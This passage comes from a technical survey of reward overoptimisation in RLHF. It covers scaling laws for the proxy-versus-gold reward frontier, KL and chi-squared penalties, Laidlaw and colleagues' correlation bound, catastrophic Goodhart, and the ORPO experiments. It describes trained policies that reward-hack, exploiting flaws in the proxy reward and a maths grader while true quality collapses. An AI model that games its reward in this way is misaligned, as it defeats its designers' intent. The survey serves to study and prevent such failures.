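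Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-$n$, the derivative is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$ and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. For RL, the derivative is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $d=\exp(a/b-1)$ and the gain is $b\exp(a/b-1)$.

The next table is purely illustrative. It uses invented coefficients, $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ and $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ for RL.

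| KL (nats) | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 0.02 |

Best-of-$n$ needs about 150 samples to reach a divergence of 4 nats and about 24 million to reach 16, so it usually becomes impractical before the gain disappears. RL has no such limit. The example reflects two patterns that Gao and colleagues observed. RL used more divergence than best-of-$n$, and its gold reward peaked higher when plotted against proxy reward.

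The height of the peak depended strongly on the proxy. In the RL runs, the same value of $a$ fit all reward-model sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example, cutting $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak gain and move the peak from 55 to about 400 nats. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size had much less effect on where the peak occurred. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

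Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients in terms of two kinds of proxy error. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, one half if the true reward and the noise have equal variance. This lowers the slope $a$ but never makes the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if the errors grow with distance. For example, if longer answers are always better among the anchor's responses, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to errors of this type.

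The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the pattern on a single prompt can be erratic. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

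### Why the penalty looked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several values of $\beta$. The runs all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger $\beta$ only made a run level off sooner. They compared the penalty to early stopping, because a penalised policy was about as good as an unpenalised one stopped at the same distance.

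The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, but it did not raise the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, the other RL experiments used no penalty.

This equivalence is expected in theory because small updates that each start from the previous policy add up, as the three-response example showed. In general, $k$ exact updates with coefficient $c$ multiply the anchor's probabilities by $e^{k\tilde R/c}$, which gives the tilted policy with $\beta=c/k$. An ideal run without a penalty towards the anchor therefore passes through the penalised optima for smaller and smaller $\beta$, so choosing when to stop is the same as choosing $\beta$. Real PPO runs only approximate this path, as the difference in proxy reward shows.

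If the finding is general, changing $\beta$ only moves the policy along the frontier. Tuning it can find the peak, but raising the peak requires changing something else, such as the reward model or its data. One unpenalised run with saved checkpoints would trace the same frontier as a series of runs at different $\beta$. The penalty would still be convenient, because a penalised run can settle at a moderate distance without anyone deciding when to stop it.

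Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits each update, which implicitly restrains the policy's drift from the anchor even at $\beta=0$. Their experiment therefore compared the implicit restraint alone with the implicit and explicit restraints together. They did not know why the implicit restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one. If that difference is real, true reward depends on how the policy reaches a given distance as well as on the distance itself.

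The synthetic judge is a further limitation. Reward models may share errors that people do not make, so a proxy would look safer when judged by a gold model than it is. The set-up also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

### Later measurements

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall of true reward in several settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold reward model in the same way and describes true performance as improving at first and then often declining.

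Direct preference methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model. Inverting the tilt formula gives $\tilde R=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, so designers can fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, using this log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ and models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They took the judgments of the language model GPT-4 as the true reward. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the constraint loosened, and runs with loose constraints reached their highest win rates after only a quarter of the training data.

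The RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about as well, so the results support a win rate that rises and then falls but don't confirm the logarithm in the RL law. *RePO* (2025) later applied the RL law to a direct method that has no anchor, replacing $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses, and reported an accurate fit. Since the same curve fits when $d$ is not a distance from an anchor, a good fit is weak evidence about the role of that distance.

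Rafailov and colleagues also found that larger models overoptimised less, as did models trained with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. A penalty on length changed the frontier but did not prevent overoptimisation, and it made the policy worse at small distances.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested newer reward models that read two stories and write a verdict. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on Reddit votes. They used an online form of DPO, which gets its comparisons from the current policy's own responses, and varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002. The smallest value gave the best policy. The peak gold Elo rating rose from 357 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta=0.002$, at recorded distances of about 0.06 and 0.89 nats, although $\beta=0.02$ did slightly better than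 0.01.

These results look like the rising side of a frontier, where a weaker penalty helps because the policy hasn't yet reached its peak. They do not test the early-stopping claim, which requires comparing runs at equal distance. The saved divergences had been smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a frontier or a safe distance from them.

#### Retraining the reward model

Designers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their RL law to estimate the benefit. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, then $k$ rounds that each cover $d/k$ give a total gain of

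$$d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

This curve peaks at $k$ times the distance and $k$ times the height of the one-round curve, so each round adds the same gain. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some maximum $k$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the process with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation. Restarting also breaks the formula's assumption that the distances from each round add up.

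#### How the peak grows with data

The founding study found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and contains no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction $p$ of responses is relevant to a given prompt, a policy can at best pick the highest of about $2pM$ draws. Together with the distance ceiling, this gives

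$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence budget. Beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats, more distance can't help, and it risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

The test used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, both for best-of-$n$ and for direct reweighting of the anchor's samples. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well. The experiments included no policy training and no human labels. PPO uses more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so its gold reward may peak at a much larger divergence than the rule suggests.

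#### Where the early-stopping claim stands

None of these later measurements repeats the original comparison of PPO runs at equal distance with and without a penalty. So the narrow claim that changing $\beta$ alone moves a policy along one frontier still rests mainly on one experiment with one pair of model sizes. The theory of ideal updates supports this claim, and the newer $\beta$ sweeps are compatible with it. Gao and colleagues tested it only with a KL penalty, so it may not hold for a chi-squared penalty.

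Distance alone does not determine true reward, as the contrast between PPO and best-of-$n$ already shows. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports higher win rates from a GPT judge when the KL penalty is replaced with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, and reports that resetting the anchor during training also beat a fixed penalty. These results suggest that a different training procedure can produce a better policy than tuning $\beta$ can. The paper also notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

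### Finding the peak without seeing the true reward

A designer who can't see the true reward can't locate its peak from the proxy reward, the divergence and the training loss alone. Two possible true rewards could agree on the anchor's usual responses and disagree on unusual ones. Comparisons collected near the anchor would then lead to the same proxy in both cases, and hence to the same training run with the same logs, yet the peaks could be far apart. Finding the peak requires either evidence about the true reward far from the anchor or an assumption about how the proxy fails.

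Several obvious signals of a policy's true quality have proved unreliable in experiments. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the training loss and with how often the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of responses correctly. Neither was strongly related to win rate, and among models of the same size, ranking accuracy had no visible relationship with it. Raychev and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy before policy training can also mislead. Training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. In another comparison, a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original, less accurate judge.

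The most direct solution is to measure the true reward at a few checkpoints by asking people to score them, then use the fitted law to help extrapolate. Dividing the RL law by $d$ gives $R/d=a-b\log d$, a straight line in $\log d$, so two checkpoints are enough to estimate both coefficients. In the illustrative example, gains of 0.92 at 4 nats and 1.29 at 16 nats correctly place the peak at about 55 nats. But if the second measurement were 1.35, less than 5% too high, the estimate would move to about 95 nats.

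An error of this size may reduce the gain only slightly, because the peak is broad. Under the RL law, a policy at $x$ times the best $d$ gets a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the peak gain, whatever the coefficients. Stopping at 95 nats instead of 55 would lose only about 5% of it. For larger errors, overshooting loses more than undershooting by the same factor. A policy at a quarter of the best divergence gets 85% of the peak gain, and one at four times the best divergence gets 61%. For best-of-$n$, the figures are 75% and 0%. Under these curves, stopping early is safer when the position of the peak is uncertain.

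A cheaper option is a pilot study with a gold model in place of people. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both policy sizes, so a designer could look for the peak with a small policy and apply the result to a larger one. The distance would not carry over to a different reward model or training method. The pilot could also find the wrong peak, because a gold model can miss flaws too. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories at the gold judge's peak began with the same line. When they had a different model compare peak policies from two types of judge, the type that the gold judge usually favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

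Other methods use signs of trouble in the training run or in the scores. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient size correlated with the reward model's accuracy. In one run, where a language model graded answers to school mathematics problems, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the grader and its true reward collapsed. Their theory links large gradients to sharp peaks in the proxy, where small changes in a response produce large changes in score. They note that the theory does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region, so a designer who watched only the gradient could miss that kind of error.

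For best-of-$n$ on problems with right and wrong answers, the upper tails of the score distributions determine whether more samples help. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. About 64% of answers that score above 2 are correct, but only about 7% of those that score above 5 are. A very large $n$ therefore mostly selects wrong answers, even though correct ones score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that fits a mixture of normal distributions to the scores of the responses drawn so far, without using the true reward. Scores alone do not show which part of the mixture contains the correct answers, so such a rule has to assume this. It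 also needs an accurate fit in the far tail, where there are few samples.

A designer can also make best-of-$n$ less aggressive. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* studies a version that picks among the $n$ candidates at random, with probabilities that increase with their scores. As $n$ grows, this version approaches the tilted policy for a fixed $\beta$ instead of moving farther and farther from the anchor. This version reduced overoptimisation, especially with poor proxies, but the designer still has to choose $\beta$.

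## When closeness guarantees a true improvement

If designers can't score the trained policy's behaviour, they have to assume something about how the proxy fails. Laidlaw and colleagues propose an assumption that concerns only the anchor's behaviour and prove that it guarantees a true improvement for some policies. The guarantee holds if one measures distance by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, but not by the usual KL divergence between action probabilities.

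### Correlation under the anchor

Suppose that someone records both rewards for every state and action that the anchor visits. Under the anchor's occupancy measure $\mu_0$, each reward has an average $J(\pi_0,\cdot)$ and a standard deviation, $\sigma_R$ for the true reward and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the proxy. Their correlation is

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right].$$

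Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy *r-correlated* if $r$ is positive. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour the anchor never shows. Earlier definitions of a good proxy were stricter. One required the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, and another assumed the two never differ by more than a fixed constant. Average speed in the traffic simulator correlates with commute time under ordinary driving, but it meets neither of these earlier conditions because commute times grow without limit once a car blocks the ramp.

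Designers can obtain a correlated proxy by training a network to predict true-reward scores for the anchor's behaviour. If the network's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Reward models in RLHF usually learn from comparisons instead of scores, so this result does not directly apply to them.

A policy trained on a proxy can earn less true reward than the anchor, even when the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the anchor. This happened in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested when they trained without a penalty. They define *reward hacking* as this outcome.

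### The theorem

For any policy $\pi$ with occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)}\right).$$

The left side is the true improvement over the anchor in standard deviations. The right side contains the proxy improvement, also in standard deviations, and a penalty for distance.

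The theorem requires that the correlation $r$ be positive, that both rewards have finite, non-zero variance under the anchor, and that the trained policy visit only state-action pairs that the anchor also visits. If the trained policy visits any others, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem holds for any training algorithm, however large the proxy's largest error is.

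The proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists being multiplied. Here it implies that moving from the anchor to $\pi$ can't change the average of any quantity by more than that quantity's standard deviation under the anchor times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the anchor. The combination $\tilde Z-rZ$ has variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$, so

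$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]-r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

Solving for $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]$ gives the theorem.

Applying the same inequality to $\tilde Z$ alone shows that the proxy gain $g$, in standard deviations, can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The ratio $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is therefore at most 1, and it measures how efficiently the policy turns distance into proxy reward. The bound is positive only if

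$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The ratio must exceed 0.87 when $r=0.5$, 0.60 when $r=0.8$ and 0.31 when $r=0.95$.

When $r=0.8$, a policy that gains 1.6 standard deviations of proxy reward at $\chi^2=4$ has a ratio of 0.8. The bound is $(1.6-0.6\times2)/0.8=0.5$, so its true reward must be at least half a standard deviation above the anchor's. A policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at $\chi^2=16$ has a larger proxy gain but a ratio of only 0.5, and its bound is $(2-0.6\times4)/0.8=-0.5$. This policy may still be an improvement, but the theorem guarantees only that it loses no more than half a standard deviation of true reward.

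Laidlaw and colleagues show that a weaker correlation does not give a stronger guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, the bound is at most $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is $0.50\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at $r=0.8$ and $0.27\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at $r=0.5$.

The three-response example from the first section shows how the bound behaves as a KL penalty weakens. The correlation there is only 0.27, so the ratio must exceed 0.962.

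| β | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Ratio | Bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.997 | at least +0.010 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.988 | at least +0.017 | +0.021 |
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.852 | 0.946 | at least −0.025 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | 1.808 | 2.206 | 0.820 | at least −0.583 | −0.367 |

Both the bound and the actual change turn negative between $\beta=2$ and $\beta=1$. The ratio starts near 1 because a slight tilt changes each response's probability almost in proportion to its proxy score, which is the most efficient way to raise the proxy reward. A stronger tilt concentrates probability on the highest-scoring response, and the ratio falls. So for a single prompt, any positive correlation guarantees that a small enough tilt improves the true objective, which fits the initial rise in the measured frontiers.

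### Improvements that the bound misses

With many prompts, the bound can fail to guarantee any improvement, even for small steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards without leaving the anchor's range of behaviour, but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

The construction for $r=0.5$ has two kinds of prompt. Two thirds of prompts have a good answer, with true and proxy rewards of 1, and a bad answer, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The anchor gives each answer half the time. The other third get a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1, whatever the policy does. Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.67 and the proxy by 0.33. But however far the policy moves, the ratio $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ stays at 0.5, below the required 0.87.

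Three quarters of the proxy's variance in this example comes from differences between prompts, which no policy can change. If we subtract from each reward its average over the anchor's answers to the same prompt, we remove those differences without affecting any policy's improvement. The correlation becomes 1, and the theorem guarantees the full gain. A proxy may therefore rank the answers to a given prompt well even if its correlation with the true reward is low across the anchor's answers to all prompts.

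Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that it is hard to state general conditions under which the bound can be positive. They still recommend maximising it. The anchor itself has a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound exactly can't be worse than the anchor on the true reward. Dropping constants gives the training objective

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

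If the correlation is perfect, no penalty is needed. As $r$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ approaches $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, and at that value no policy can score higher than the anchor on this objective.

### Rare departures and the choice of divergence

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the true reward's variance unrelated to the proxy. Suppose all of that variance comes from one terrible response, which the anchor gives one time in a million and the proxy scores as average. Its true reward can then be 600 standard deviations below average. A policy that gives this response one time in a thousand loses 0.6 standard deviations of true reward. The policy's KL divergence from the anchor is only 0.006 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1, which is large enough that the theorem does not rule out the loss.

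A rarer and worse response can do the same harm at a smaller KL divergence, so $r$ and a KL budget alone can't guarantee a true improvement. Chi-squared divergence works because it squares the change in each response's frequency and divides by the anchor's frequency. Moving probability to a rare response therefore increases the divergence in proportion to how bad that response could be without much reducing the correlation.

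The example also shows that the theorem's first premise is hard to establish. If a designer estimated the correlation $r$ from 1,000 of the anchor's responses, the sample would almost certainly miss the terrible one. On all the others, the true reward rises exactly in line with the proxy, so the estimate would be 1 and the formula for $\lambda$ would give no penalty. The theorem requires the correlation over all the anchor's possible responses, including those it gives only once in a million times.

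#### Heavy-tailed errors

A proxy can also score some rare responses far too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case by writing the proxy as the true reward plus an error, $\tilde R=R+X$. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, there are policies with both arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor.

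One such policy raises the probability of a reward above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and leaves relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores more than $t$. The divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{p_t}$, where $p_t$ is the anchor's probability of exceeding $t$. If the reward has a heavy tail under the anchor, $\log\frac{1}{p_t}$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

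In an earlier example, where a reward exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a policy could gain thousands of points within 0.1 nats. If the proxy's error has such a tail, the same change in policy can raise the proxy reward without improving the true reward. The ceilings on gains imply that if the true reward has light tails, its possible improvement shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the anchor's, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

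They note that this is a weakness of KL divergence even between occupancy measures. A chi-squared limit does cap the proxy gain when the tail is $1/t^3$. With even fatter tails, the proxy's variance under the anchor would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a fixed penalty coefficient and a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the policy that training produces depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow, possibly along with the true reward. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence, or adjusting $\beta$ to reach a chosen divergence as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a cap, a policy can keep raising the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, so Kwa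 and colleagues expect little or no true improvement.

#### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true reward $R$, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward is unbounded above. The weight $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{R/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, and independence means that the second factor does not change the distribution of $R$. The tilt therefore affects the true reward exactly as if the proxy had no error, as long as the tails are thin enough for the optimum to exist.

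Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they show that it is hard to weaken. In one counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true quality, but only responses of ordinary quality have any error at all. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly selects ordinary responses with large errors, so true quality levels off. They suggest that this general kind of dependence between error and true quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails.

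Those tests covered two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat did too. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one diagnostic plot showed some sign of a heavy tail and another did not.

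Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and an average score less than 0.03 higher, so the sequence is a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so better ones may exist.

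This is good evidence against easy exploits of these two reward models. It is weaker evidence about proxies in general, because both models date from 2024 or earlier and because a light-tailed proxy suggests but does not prove that its error is light-tailed. Clipping the proxy to a fixed range would remove a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

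### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. In the insulin example, a penalty on action probabilities stays small while the harm accumulates, but a penalty on occupancies grows as soon as the patient spends more time at glucose levels that are rare under the anchor.

They also prove that the same problem arises for any action penalty that is an *f-divergence*, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, or an increasing rescaling of one. For each such penalty, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the anchor on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

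The environment in the proof has a good state and a bad state, and the system can move from the good state to the bad one but not back. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. Under the anchor policy, the system spends 10% of its time in these two states and the rest in states where the rewards agree and actions have no effect, so the correlation between the two rewards is 0.8.

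When the discount factor is 0.99 and the anchor slips with probability 1% at each step, a policy that slips with probability 2% raises the proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. Its average KL divergence from the anchor is about 0.00013 nats per step, so the penalty coefficient would have to exceed 250 for the penalty to outweigh the proxy gain. With a discount factor of 0.999, the coefficient would have to be about ten times as large. Comparing occupancies avoids the false assurance of a small KL divergence, because the policy's ratio of proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.32, well below the 0.6 required to guarantee a true improvement.

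For a language model that answers once, the two comparisons are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this also holds for KL divergence when each token counts as a separate action, because a given text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. They expect the equivalence to fail for models that hold conversations over several turns or use tools, since the models' outputs don't fully determine the replies they receive.

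### Tests in five environments

To penalise the distance between occupancies, a program has to estimate it. In Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the trained policy's visits from the anchor's. When the discriminator is optimal, its output $d(s,a)$ is the log-ratio of the two occupancies. The program subtracts an amount proportional to $e^{d(s,a)}$ from the proxy reward, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats.

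They tested it in the traffic, insulin and tomato-watering simulators, in a simulated pandemic, and on a language model. The traffic anchor imitated a standard model of human driving. The insulin anchor imitated an existing controller, and the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown and the proxy left out political downsides. The anchor there imitated a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones. The tomato anchor was trained on the true reward, then modified to take random actions 10% of the time.

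Each combination of penalty and coefficient had five runs with different random seeds. The next table shows the median true reward at the reported best coefficient, converted to a share of attainable gain.

| Penalty | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities, KL | 70% | −3% | 1% | 18% |
| Action probabilities, chi-squared | 73% | −8% | 0% | 14% |
| State occupancy, KL | 70% | 49% | 21% | 45% |
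| State occupancy, chi-squared | 7% | 61% | 16% | 120% |
| State–action occupancy, KL | 76% | 81% | 6% | 37% |
| State–action occupancy, chi-squared | 84% | 86% | 11% | 124% |

Penalties on action probabilities gained almost nothing with insulin or in the pandemic, while the best occupancy penalties gained 86% with insulin and 21% in the pandemic. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is less consistent. The best result in the pandemic used KL, and state-only chi-squared did badly in traffic. In the tomato world, the full results include a KL run with a true reward of 7.62, while the summary table lists 7.07. Using the better run would raise KL's share from 45% to 66%, but chi-squared still did much better.

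Medians can also hide failed runs. In traffic, the KL penalty on state occupancy had a median true reward of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6 across five seeds (both in thousands), so at least one run must have collapsed.

For the language model, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. The chi-squared penalty improved the true reward by 0.57 points and the KL penalty by 0.44. As judged by a separate language model, the chi-squared policy's answers beat the anchor's in 52.8% of comparisons, and the KL policy's answers beat the anchor's in 51.5%. Win rates for the chi-squared seeds ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, but one KL seed won only 11.9% of comparisons.

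#### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. The shares in the table are therefore what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning. In the traffic simulator, cutting the state–action chi-squared coefficient to a quarter of its best value lowered the median true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, far below the anchor's −2.28.

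The theorem's coefficient is $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For state–action chi-squared, the best coefficient was $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in the traffic, insulin and tomato simulators, which matches the theorem only if $r$ is about 0.98. In the pandemic simulator it was $0.02\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$. If the true correlations were lower than these coefficients imply, the best policies used weaker penalties than the theorem's, and their success depended partly on luck or on the particular environment.

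A designer who assumed $r=0.87$ everywhere would have used a coefficient of $0.5\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The full results also show that this rule would have obtained 67% of the attainable gain in traffic, 74% with insulin, −1% in the pandemic and 103% with tomatoes. A cautious rule can therefore keep much of the benefit in some environments, but not in all of them.

Stronger regularisation did not always make the policy safer. At a coefficient of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the insulin policy scored −113.3 (in thousands), well below the anchor's −72.6. Since the anchor should be the best policy at that coefficient, the loss probably came from imperfect optimisation or a poor estimate of the divergence. The guarantee holds for the exact divergence, but training uses only the discriminator's estimate.

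### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but optimise the worst case directly. They consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the anchor, with a fixed mean and variance, and look for the policy that maximises the lowest possible reward across this set (a *max-min* problem).

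The worst-case reward for a given policy has a simple form. It is a linear combination of the proxy reward and the occupancy ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$, and it is lowest where the policy goes much more often than the anchor without earning much proxy reward. Substituting it gives a new bound on the true improvement, in standard deviations:

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)-g^2}.$$

The formula can be explained geometrically by treating the proxy reward, the true reward and the policy's move away from the anchor as three arrows. The true reward is at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, where $\cos\phi=r$, and the move is at an angle $\theta$ to the proxy, where $\cos\theta=g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the worst case, the true reward and the move lie on opposite sides of the proxy, so the angles add and the true gain is $\sqrt{\chi^2}\cos(\theta+\phi)$. This gain is positive when $\theta+\phi$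 is less than 90 degrees.

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same condition, so the new bound guarantees improvement for the same policies, but the guaranteed improvement is larger. At $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1.6 at $\chi^2=4$ now guarantees a true gain of 0.56 standard deviations instead of 0.50. For a policy that moves exactly in the proxy's direction, the guarantee at the same $r$ rises from $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to $0.8\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the three-response example at $\beta=2$, the bound equals the actual gain of 0.021, because only two true rewards are consistent with the correlation there and the example uses the worse one.

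Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates between policy updates, so it underestimated how unusual some behaviour was. The resulting policies still visited states and actions that the anchor never reached, which violates a premise of the theorem. More discriminator training reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case reward.

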